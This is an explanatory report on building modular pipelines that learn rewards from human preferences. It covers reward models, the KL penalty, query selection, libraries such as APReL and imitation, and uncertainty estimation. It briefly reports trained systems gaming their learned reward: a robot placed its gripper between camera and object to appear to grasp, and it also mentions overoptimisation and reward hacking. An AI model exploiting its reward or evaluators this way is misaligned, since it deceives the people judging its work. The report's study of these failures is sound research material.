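# Modular pipelines for learning rewards from human preferences

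## The three parts of preference learning and what passes between them

Preference learning trains an AI system from people's choices between examples of its behaviour. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the rule that assigns the reward. In preference learning, a person picks the better of two attempts, and a second model learns from many such choices to assign the reward instead. The method was developed in simulated robotics and video games. It later became a standard stage in training chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

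Most systems that learn rewards from human preferences have the same few parts. The policy is the model being trained, which acts or writes responses. The reward model learns from human comparisons to give any behaviour a numerical score. A query is a pair of behaviours that a person chooses between, and a query selection rule picks which pairs to ask about. The policy optimiser is the algorithm that changes the policy to earn more reward. In principle, an engineer can replace any of these without changing the others, but how far that holds in practice is a central question for anyone who builds or modifies such a system.

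### Why people compare instead of writing a reward

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one evaluator's time, while the policy gained about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which multiplied the robot's backward roll by a weighted sum of its height and other terms. The robot trained with that function also did a backflip, but much less elegantly. This is one task, and the people who made both versions judged the results, but it illustrates how a behaviour that is easy to recognise can be hard to specify.

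Rewards for other tasks are harder to write. A reward for scrambling an egg would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that roughly captures the task can reward behaviour nobody wanted. The usual alternative is to demonstrate the task, but a person cannot easily demonstrate movement for a robot that has many joints and is shaped unlike a human.

People are asked to compare outputs instead of scoring them out of ten because they find it hard to score consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early trials people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

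A comparison reflects only what the person can see. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

### The 2017 design

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the system that learned the backflip, and today's pipelines descend from it. They credit the basic approach to papers by Akrour and co-workers from 2012 and 2014. Those systems handled small problems and assumed that the reward was a linear function of hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and had people compare short clips instead of whole trajectories. They gathered roughly a hundred times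 more comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

Their system runs three processes asynchronously, so each goes on without waiting for the others:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator and produces trajectories, which are records of what it observed and did at each step. A conventional reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximise the reward that the reward model predicts. The policy never receives the real score. In the Atari games the researchers even painted over the part of the screen that displays it.
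2. Query selection cuts clips of one to two seconds out of those trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. The person answers left, right, tie or can't tell, typically in three to five seconds.
3. Reward fitting trains the reward model on the collected answers by ordinary supervised learning.

The policy passes trajectories to query selection, query selection passes comparisons to reward fitting, and reward fitting passes the reward model's parameters back to the policy. The person's answers affect the policy only through the reward model. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes this as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

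The separation helps because the two kinds of learning need very different amounts of data. Deep reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone will grade. A reward model can learn from a small sample and then score everything else without more human feedback. Christiano and colleagues say in the full paper that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, but in the conference abstract they say about 0.1%. The first figure is safer to quote because, with their Atari settings, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. They estimate that this much labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

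With 700 comparisons per task, the policies nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. The Atari results were more mixed. The policies matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run.

The parts already depended on one another, though. Any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the task could in principle serve as the optimiser, but the reward model keeps changing while the policy trains on it. Christiano and colleagues therefore used only policy gradient methods, which they expected to cope with a changing reward. In the robotics tasks they also had to retune the bonus that keeps the policy exploring, because the standard setting assumes a fixed reward. They also could not collect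 all the comparisons at the start. When they tried this in Pong, the agent learned to rally for ever without trying to score.

### From a choice to a number

A person supplies a choice and the policy needs a number. The usual bridge is a model for ranking things from paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

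$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. In the 2017 system, R(A) is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for each step of clip A. So the person judges whole clips, but the policy still gets a reward at every step.

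Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the observed choices likely, which comes to minimising a cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

If the person picked A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. For a tie, each is one half. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people marked "can't tell".

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2.0 and clip B a total of 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is σ(1.0) = 0.731. If the person prefers A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313, and training pushes the two scores further apart. If the person prefers B, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313, and training pushes the scores together. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.269 in the first case and 0.731 in the second. The model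 therefore changes little when it already gave the actual choice a high probability.

If the clips' rewards are instead 7.0 and 6.0, the probability is still 0.731. Adding five to every reward leaves all the other predictions unchanged too. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that comparisons identify only differences in reward. The zero point is arbitrary, so someone has to fix it before passing the rewards to the policy optimiser. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to zero mean and a constant spread.

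People also make mistakes, and the plain formula gives mistakes almost no probability when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.731 to 0.708. With this change, the formula still assumes that all raters share one underlying scale of better and worse.

### The language-model version

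When the policy is a language model, a query is a prompt with two responses, and the reward model scores a whole response at once. The bigger change is that training starts with a model that has already learned to write from an enormous body of text, whereas the 2017 policies began as random networks. Careless reward training can ruin that ability.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, using a method that became standard. The team first trained GPT-3 further to imitate demonstrations that contractors had written, on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings with the Bradley-Terry loss. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since nine ranked responses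 yield 36 pairs. Finally, the team trained the supervised model against the reward model on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

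The policy does not train on the raw reward. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π wrote, r the reward model and π_ref a frozen reference policy, usually the supervised model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets its price. For a single response the penalty is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). So if the policy has become 20 times likelier than the reference to write some response, and β is 0.1, a reward of 2.0 shrinks to about 1.7.

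Ziegler and colleagues, who had used the same penalty on smaller models, argue that it preserves some variety in what the policy writes and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task, because people judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent. Ouyang and colleagues added it to counter overoptimisation, in which raising the predicted reward past some point makes the behaviour worse by people's real preferences.

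This version reduces query selection more than any of the other 2017 parts. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) observe in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that standard methods treat the set of comparisons as fixed. Their pipeline restores the selection step and supports different rules for it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which merges reward fitting and policy training into one step. It trains the policy on the preference pairs with a cross-entropy loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This works because, at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a response's reward equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt, so the policy's probabilities can be used to calculate the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula.

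### When the comparisons arrive, and who makes them

Comparisons become less useful as the policy changes, because a reward model that has seen only the starting policy's responses then has to score text unlike anything in its training data. It therefore matters when people collect comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, clearly distinguishes the options.

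- Offline collection gathers every comparison before policy training, using responses from the starting policy.
- Periodic collection gathers them in a few rounds, and after each round retrains the reward model and the policy and uses the new policy to write the responses for the next one.
- Online collection gathers them continuously, with a small update to the reward model and the policy after each batch.

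Other authors use "online" more loosely. Ziegler and colleagues call their own schedule online, though they retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times during policy training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) uses "iterative online RLHF" to describe the training of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama models. Two papers may therefore disagree about whether online collection helps because their experiments used different schedules.

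The comparisons in RLHF now often come from a judge, a language model that picks the better response in place of a person. Price is the obvious reason. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a human comparison at a dollar or more and a model's at under a cent, and notes that most popular datasets for DPO-style training are now machine-judged. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites a study in which a judge's labels did about as well as human ones on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue, and another in which judges of harmfulness were close to chance on prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, and model labels are the reverse. Bias is worse for policy optimisation, because noise tends to average out over many comparisons,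 while the policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

Research papers also often use a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries using a reward function the experimenters already have. Christiano and colleagues used one that always picked the clip with the higher true score. Asghari and colleagues built theirs on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the one they were training, and drew each answer at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. Their reward models assume that answers follow this same formula, which is true by construction in those experiments but only an approximation for real people.

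## Defining the modules and their interfaces

To replace one part of a preference-learning system, an engineer has to know the part's interface, meaning what it takes in and what it outputs. The three processes of the 2017 system are too coarse for replacing parts individually. Its query selection step chose the clips, showed them to a person and recorded the answers, but someone testing a new selection rule should not have to touch the code that collects answers.

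Software for experimenting with these pipelines therefore tends to divide them into more modules. It usually adds a candidate generator, a source of feedback, a preference store, a schedule and an evaluator, for a total of eight.

| Module | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate generator | the current policy | the candidate pool: trajectories, or several responses to each prompt |
| Query selection rule | the pool, with the reward model's scores and uncertainties | pairs to ask about |
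| Source of feedback (person, judge or simulated teacher) | pairs | for each pair, 1 if the first is better, 0 if the second is, 0.5 for a tie |
| Preference store | pairs and answers | training data for the reward model |
| Reward model | a behaviour or response | a score and, in some designs, an uncertainty |
| Policy optimiser | the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, β | an updated policy |
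| Schedule | the label budget | the number of queries and training steps in each round |
| Evaluator | the policy | a measure of quality that does not use the learned reward |

One round of the loop runs through them in this order:

```
policy, reward_model, store = reference, new_reward_model(), empty

for n_queries, n_steps in schedule(label_budget):
    pool          = generate(policy, size = k * n_queries)
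    score, spread = reward_model(pool)
    queries       = select(pool, score, spread, n_queries)
    answers       = ask(queries)              # 1, 0 or 0.5 per pair
    store.add(queries, answers)
    reward_model  = fit(reward_model, store)
    policy        = optimise(policy, reference, reward_model, beta, n_steps)
    log(evaluate(policy))                     # ignores reward_model
```

The same loop covers all three ways of collecting comparisons. Offline collection has one round, periodic collection has a few, and online collection has many small ones. Language-model pipelines such as ActiveUltraFeedback can also follow this loop.

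### APReL

Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, describe a Python library for robotics researchers who want to learn a reward from very few questions. A single comparison gives at most one bit of information, so most of the library concerns what to ask. Users can replace six things:

- The query type. A question can ask which of several trajectories is best, allow "about equal" as an answer to a pair, or ask for a full ranking.
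- The user model, a formula for how likely a person with a given reward is to give each answer. The usual choice is a softmax, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The belief distribution, which holds a probability for every possible reward and changes by Bayes' theorem after each answer.
- The acquisition function, which measures how useful a question would be. The library includes five.
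- The query optimiser, which searches for the question with the highest value, or for a batch of them.
- The assessment, which checks the learned reward against information from the person.

In exchange, the library requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features. The user writes a function that turns each trajectory into these features, which are a few numbers, and the library learns only the weights. Bıyık and colleagues describe this as a common assumption that keeps the Bayesian calculation tractable. The built-in query optimiser also searches a fixed set of trajectories that the user generates beforehand, and the environment has to follow the OpenAI Gym format, a standard interface for simulators.

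Two of APReL's acquisition functions, disagreement and regret, pick two candidate rewards and then need the best trajectory under each. Finding that trajectory would normally take a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm. APReL has no policy optimiser and instead picks the best trajectory from its fixed set, though users can add their own planner. So even in a library with cleanly separated modules, a selection rule can depend on how good the optimiser is.

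The worked example in APReL's documentation, *Example*, uses a version of MountainCar, a simulation in which a car has to rock backwards to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The pool is ten random trajectories, which makes 45 possible pairs, and the features are the car's lowest position, highest position and average speed. After ten answers from one person, the weights were −0.28, 0.73 and 0.62. The developers then trained a policy on this reward with separate software, and the car reached the flag. Much of this success came from the features, though, because all three are closely related to getting up the hill.

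### The imitation library

The *imitation* library (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) implements seven algorithms that learn from demonstrations or preferences. One reimplements Christiano and colleagues' method, with neural networks for the reward and the policy. Gleave and colleagues write that users can change either network, the reinforcement learning algorithm or its optimiser without changing the library's code. Users can choose any of the seven reinforcement learning algorithms in Stable Baselines3, a popular library.

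This works because the library wraps the simulator and replaces its reward with the learned one, so the reinforcement learning code runs unchanged. Lambert similarly describes the reward model in RLHF as replacing the part of the environment that returns rewards.

The *preference comparisons* module in imitation follows the loop above closely. The user passes in a trajectory generator (a policy in training or a fixed dataset), a fragmenter that cuts and pairs clips, a preference gatherer, a reward trainer and a query schedule. The store keeps every comparison unless the user sets a maximum, in which case it drops the oldest first.

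The example in imitation's *Preference Comparisons* documentation trains a policy to balance a pendulum, using 200 comparisons over five iterations. The library collects a tenth of the comparisons before any policy training. It spreads the rest over the iterations by giving each point in training a weight of 1/(1+t), where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The resulting six rounds have 20, 51, 41, 34, 29 and 25 comparisons. The code trains the policy for 10,000 steps after each round, so the policy gets at least 60,000 steps, although the example specifies 50,000. This difference matters when comparing libraries at equal training time.

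Several things are harder to change. The steps run one after another, whereas the 2017 processes ran asynchronously. All clips have the same length, 100 steps by default. The only included source of feedback is a simulated teacher, which takes the simulator's true reward from the trajectories, so anyone who wants human answers has to write that module. By default, the reward trainer leaves out the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed, although it has an option to include it.

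The library explicitly enforces one dependency between modules. Its active selection rule ranks pairs of clips by how much the members of an ensemble disagree, so it stops with an error if the reward model is not an ensemble. Switching from random to active selection may therefore also require changing the reward model. The rule needs every member's score for each clip, because a single uncertainty per clip doesn't show whether the members disagree about the pair. One member can score both clips five points higher than another and still agree on the gap between them, and the predicted choice depends only on that gap. By default, the library therefore measures the variance of the gap across members.

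The policy optimiser can also use the uncertainty. The imitation library includes a wrapper that adds a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation to its average score. A positive multiple rewards the policy for trying behaviour that the ensemble members disagree about, and a negative one penalises such behaviour.

Automated tests cover 98% of the library's code, which is good evidence that the parts fit together but weaker evidence that the system still learns well after one is swapped. Gleave and colleagues' results table includes four algorithms that learn from demonstrations and none that learn from preference comparisons.

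### The zero point of the reward

An interface can specify that the reward model returns a number without specifying what the number means. A reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero point, and for language models the zero point can differ between prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that adding a different constant for each prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor any ranking of responses to the same prompt. A reward model trained by regression on numerical ratings is more constrained, because its loss pulls the average score for each prompt towards the ratings. Replacing one kind of reward model with the other can therefore shift all the scores for a prompt.

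In theory these constants have no effect on the best policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the standard formula for the policy π* that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, it implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

Only the gap between the two rewards appears, so a constant for the prompt cancels.

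Normalising a reward model's outputs can make the constants it adds to each prompt's scores affect policy training. Developers usually normalise these outputs for stability, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes. Suppose scores for responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the constants for different prompts have a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is then √10, or about 3.2. Dividing by it shrinks the gaps between responses to the same prompt to less than a third of their size, and the policy can learn only from those gaps. An equally accurate reward model without prompt constants would keep its gaps intact.

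### Episode endings

In simulated tasks, the reward's zero point can determine what the policy learns, because many simulators end an episode early when the robot falls over or the player dies. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it changes the total reward of a long episode more than that of a short one.

Suppose a robot can stay upright for 200 steps or fall after 50. Adding a constant of +1 to the reward at each step gives 200 extra points for staying up and 50 for falling, so the policy may learn to balance even if the reward model has learned nothing about balancing. Adding −1 instead makes it best to fall as soon as possible. Rescaling the rewards to zero mean also sets this constant, though probably unintentionally. The problem mostly doesn't arise with language models because the reward model scores each response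 once, whatever its length.

According to the guide to episode length for imitation, a system can solve MountainCar and CartPole, a task of balancing a pole, by learning only the sign of the reward. The guide also cites an experiment in which GAIL, which normally learns from demonstrations, reached a third of expert performance without any. An algorithm whose default sign happens to suit the task will look better than it is. This is another reason to give little weight to APReL's success on its version of MountainCar.

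Christiano and colleagues prevented episode endings from leaking information about the reward. In the robotics tasks, they replaced early endings with a penalty, which the policy had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the end of each life and each episode from the policy. By default, the imitation library stops with an error if episodes differ in length. Its developers accept overriding this check for research on the leak itself, or when the task is hard but the ending condition is trivial, such as when a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends if it falls over.

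### The scale of the reward and the KL coefficient

Comparisons give information about the scale of the reward only through how consistent the answers are. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap in total reward is 1, and if they prefer it 88% of the time, the gap is 2. If a simulated teacher always picks the better clip, no finite gap fits best and the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow. The scale then depends on regularisation and on when training stops. Imitation also caps the gap between two clips at 50 to avoid numerical overflow. With clips of 100 steps, an average difference of half a point per step reaches this limit. Beyond it, a comparison no longer changes the reward model, even if the model ranks the two clips in the wrong order.

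APReL avoids most of this. The weight vector in its worked example has length one, and a separate coefficient in the user model sets how consistent the person's answers are.

Scale matters because the policy optimiser subtracts the KL penalty directly from the reward. Doubling every reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}[2r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

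and the factor of two outside the brackets does not affect which policy is best. So doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Take a prompt with two possible responses, of which the reference policy writes the better one, A, only 10% of the time, and set β to 0.5.

| | Original rewards | Doubled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A and of B | 2.0 and 1.0 | 4.0 and 2.0 |
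| Response ranked first | A | A |
| Predicted chance that a person prefers A | 73% | 88% |
| How often the best policy writes A | 45% | 86% |
| KL divergence from the reference (nats) | 0.41 | 1.58 |

The two reward models rank every pair alike, so they have the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, though a test of their predicted probabilities could distinguish them. They lead to very different policies, and the second policy has moved almost four times as far from the reference. Recovering the first policy from the doubled rewards requires raising β to 1.0.

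Reward models differ in this way even when developers train them on the same data. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports scores from ten independently trained reward models for the same responses. The median variance was above 3.81 on every dataset, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Different zero points could explain some of that, but *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found in a similar experiment that the gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially from model to model. A value of β that worked with one reward model is therefore only a starting guess for the next. Matching the two models' spread of scores among responses to the same prompt would improve that guess.

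A single reward model can produce rewards on two scales. The reward networks described in imitation's *Reward Networks* documentation have one output for fitting the comparisons and another, often normalised, for training the policy. By default, the normalisation statistics update on each call during training, and the library saves them with the network. Someone who reloads the network can keep or remove the normalisation, so the same saved network can give two different rewards.

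The meaning of β varies between papers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) multiplies the KL penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. This report multiplies the penalty by β, so copying a value of 0.1 from here into code that uses 1/β would change the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 10.

Other equivalences between settings are less dependable than the one for rescaling. Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, and at the optimum, doing this k times has the same effect as dividing β by k. In experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the two methods matched on predicted reward, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. The formula describes where training would end up if run to completion, but real training takes a particular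 path and stops early.

### Prompt templates and tokenisers

When the policy and the reward model are both language models, the policy passes text to the reward model. Chat models use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the layout of these markers is called the prompt template. A tokeniser splits the text into the units that the model reads. Templates and tokenisers differ between model families, so if the reward model comes from a different family, the pipeline must convert the policy's output to plain text and then apply the reward model's template and tokeniser.

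Interface mistakes are easy to miss when the reward model is a language model, because it accepts any string and returns a score. Many reward models also take the score from the last token, so a missing end marker can change the score of the whole response. In a simulator, a mismatch usually causes an error. For instance, Stable Baselines3 may reorder the dimensions of an image, and the imitation library checks that the reward network and the environment agree on the format of observations and actions.

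It is less clear how much damage a wrong template does. The closest evidence concerns wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes edits that reverse a reward model's preference between two responses without changing their meaning or which one a person prefers. It also cites earlier work which found that such inconsistency lowers the quality of the policy after RLHF. A wrong template affects both responses in a pair, so part of the error may cancel.

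### The behaviour the reward model has seen

The other modules determine which behaviour the reward model learns from, and therefore where its scores are reliable. Imitation's trajectory generator returns the policy's most recent trajectories for comparison and can add some partly random ones. A policy optimiser that explores more, or changes the policy faster, gives the reward model different clips to learn from in the next round. With offline collection there is no next round, so the reward model has to score the new optimiser's behaviour without learning from it.

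*Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows that a reward model's good test score does not establish how well it will perform on unfamiliar data. In its experiments, 25 reward models performed about equally well on data like their training data, but their scores diverged on other data. The preference comparisons used in training had determined how the models behaved on familiar responses but not on unfamiliar ones.

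In the same experiments, reward models that started from the same pretrained network agreed with one another much more than models that started from different ones, and they tended to overrate the same responses. The members of an ensemble that shares one pretrained network can therefore disagree little about a response they all overrate. The reward model then passes low uncertainty to query selection, and a rule that selects for disagreement will skip that response.

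## Choosing and training the reward model

Two other modules limit the choice of reward model. Query selection may need an uncertainty estimate for each pair, and the policy optimiser needs scores on a stable scale. Within those limits, an engineer chooses the model's form, how it represents uncertainty and how to fit it.

### Scoring single steps or whole trajectories

In simulated robotics and games, the simplest reward model is a small neural network that takes the state and action at one step and outputs a number. Christiano and colleagues used two layers of 64 units for the robotics tasks and a small image network with the last four frames as input for Atari. These networks take little compute to train, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for per-step rewards like these.

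The drawback is that the model adds up the scores of a clip's steps as if a person judged each one separately. A burst of speed can look good on its own even if the robot then falls over. *Preference Transformer* (2023) introduced a reward model built on a transformer, the architecture behind language models. It scores each step in light of the rest of the clip and learns how much weight to give each step. *PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) encodes the robot's states and actions separately before relating them to each other. The model can then learn, for example, that a smooth, arcing movement is better when the object is fragile.

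Another problem is that raters apply different standards, which a single model has to average. To address this, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends PrefMMT with four "expert" heads and a router, a small network that sets each expert's weight for the whole clip.

They tested the designs on fixed sets of human comparisons. Each reward model assigned rewards to an existing dataset of robot behaviour, and a policy then learned from that dataset without collecting new data. In the table, locomotion and maze scores are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, while manipulation scores are success rates. The filtering method adapts RIME, which ignores or flips answers that strongly conflict with the predictions of an ensemble of reward models.

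| Tasks | Per-step network | Per-step network with label filtering | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6 tasks) | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Mazes (2 tasks) | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Manipulation (5 tasks) | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

Yuan and colleagues print 84.3 for PrefMoE on locomotion, but their six task scores average 83.5.

Most of the improvement comes from switching to PrefMMT. The mixture of experts adds about six points on locomotion and mazes but only about one on manipulation, which is well within the variation between runs. The manipulation labels came from 10 people and the others from 100. In a separate locomotion test, the mixture of experts made almost no difference with 10 raters but a substantial one with 100. It therefore seems worth using mainly when many people supply the labels.

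A sequence model does not always score higher than a per-step network. On one task, closing a window, the per-step network had the highest score, though only by about a point. On the mazes in Zhao and colleagues' tests, an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, scored 9.4 and the per-step network scored 17.3. The two papers share several authors, and neither tested a reward model that keeps learning while the policy changes.

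Sequence models also change how rewards are computed during policy training. PrefMMT takes in a sliding window of recent steps and uses the last reward in its output for the current step. The same state and action can therefore get different rewards depending on what came before, although most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward for a given state and action stays the same.

### Scalar heads and written judgements

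For language models, the standard reward model is a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by a scalar head. The head computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, the network's last internal representation of the text. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the embedding has 4,096 numbers. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that fitting only the head amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two embeddings, but developers usually train the whole network. Asghari and colleagues tried replacing the linear head with a small neural network and found no improvement in the algorithms that don't model uncertainty.

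The alternative is a generative judge, which reads both responses, writes out its reasoning and then picks the better one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* that judges do better than scalar models on hard comparisons but worse on easy ones. Judges also need far more compute, because they write hundreds of tokens where a scalar model needs a single pass. Wu and colleagues trained one model that answers immediately and writes out reasoning only when its confidence is low. It was as accurate as reasoning every time and used 22.5% fewer tokens.

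A bigger difficulty is that a judge returns a choice, while the policy optimiser needs a number. The usual solution is to have the judge compare each response with a reference response, then use the probability it assigns to the word that would name the new response as better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that judges were clearly better at ranking responses than scalar models trained on the same preference labels, but that most of this advantage disappeared when these probabilities served as the reward. Once a judge has written out its reasoning, the probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so it gives little indication of how much better the response is.

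Wang and colleagues instead compare each response with several fixed "anchor" responses and use the number of wins as the reward. They used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train a policy that reasons before answering. The policy scored 33.2% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 with a scalar reward model, 35.8% with a judge's probabilities and 39.4% with wins against anchors. Taking the majority of eight judgements per comparison raised the last score to 41.3%. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because it was also trained on written explanations of the human choices and the scalar model was not.

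The computation required grows quickly. With eight responses per prompt, eight anchors and eight votes per comparison, each prompt needs 512 written judgements, whereas a scalar model needs eight passes. Judges can also contradict themselves by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so a pipeline that compares responses with one another needs a rule for breaking it.

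*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes using one model to write the reasoning and a second, with a scalar head, to read it and output the scores. This gives the optimiser ordinary numbers, but generating the reasoning still takes extra compute. A plain scalar head is still the sensible starting point for a pipeline that has to score every response during training. A judge is easier to justify when the comparisons are hard and there are few responses to score.

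### One model, an ensemble or an epistemic network

A single reward model is enough if the selection rule picks queries at random and the optimiser does not use uncertainty estimates. A rule that selects pairs on which predictions disagree needs several predictions for each pair.

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of three networks. They trained each on its own bootstrap sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement so that some are repeated and others left out. This makes the networks differ most where few comparisons constrain them. The reward is the average of the three outputs, each normalised separately.

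Three copies of a tiny network need little compute, but three copies of a nine-billion-parameter language model need a lot. Developers therefore usually share one large network, the backbone, and duplicate only the heads. Asghari and colleagues built an elaborate version called an epistemic neural network, where "epistemic" refers to uncertainty that more data would reduce, as opposed to randomness in people's answers. Melikidze and colleagues also use this kind of reward model.

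The network takes an extra input Z, a whole number from 0 to 100, which selects a head. If h is the backbone's embedding of a prompt and response, the output is

$$r(h, Z) = \begin{cases} m_0(h) & Z = 0 \\ p_Z(h) + d_Z(h) & Z = 1, \dots, 100 \end{cases}$$

- The point-estimate head m₀ gives the reward that the policy trains on. It has two hidden layers of 1,024 units.
- The 100 prior networks p_Z have two hidden layers of 256 units. They start with random weights and never train.
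- The 100 differential networks d_Z have two hidden layers of 1,024 units and train on the comparisons.

Each prior network adds its own arbitrary function to its member's prediction. The differential network learns to correct for this function where there are comparisons, so the members' predictions converge there but still differ elsewhere. All 100 members can therefore train on the same comparisons without bootstrapping.

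After each batch of 64 comparisons, the system updates the backbone and the point-estimate head together. It then freezes the backbone and updates each differential network, so the uncertainty heads never alter the embedding used for the main reward. Asghari and colleagues report that these heads add well under 5% to the model's parameters.

Because the heads share an embedding, none of them can detect a flaw that it leaves out, so they may all overrate the same responses, as the ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* did. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates uncertainty that shows up as disagreement between ensemble members from uncertainty that does not, and reports that the share showing up as disagreement grows with model size. That is encouraging, but the paper studies ordinary language models, so the result may not hold for heads on a single backbone.

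*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of estimating uncertainty in language reward models:

- several small heads on a frozen backbone
- several sets of small trainable add-ons throughout the network, called LoRA adapters
- random deletion of parts of the embedding, called dropout, in a model trained with DPO
- a Bayesian linear head, which computes uncertainty from how well the training comparisons cover a response's embedding

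The Bayesian head did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small heads on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when the backbone had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose language model. LoRA adapters and DPO, which train more than a head, depended less on the starting model. The comparison covered only the quality of the predictions and uncertainty estimates, so it doesn't show which method produces the best policy.

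*RewardUQ* also recommends penalising heads whose scores drift from zero. Otherwise, the arbitrary constant in each head's scores inflates the spread between heads. This matters most when the optimiser penalises the uncertainty of single responses.

### Fitting the model

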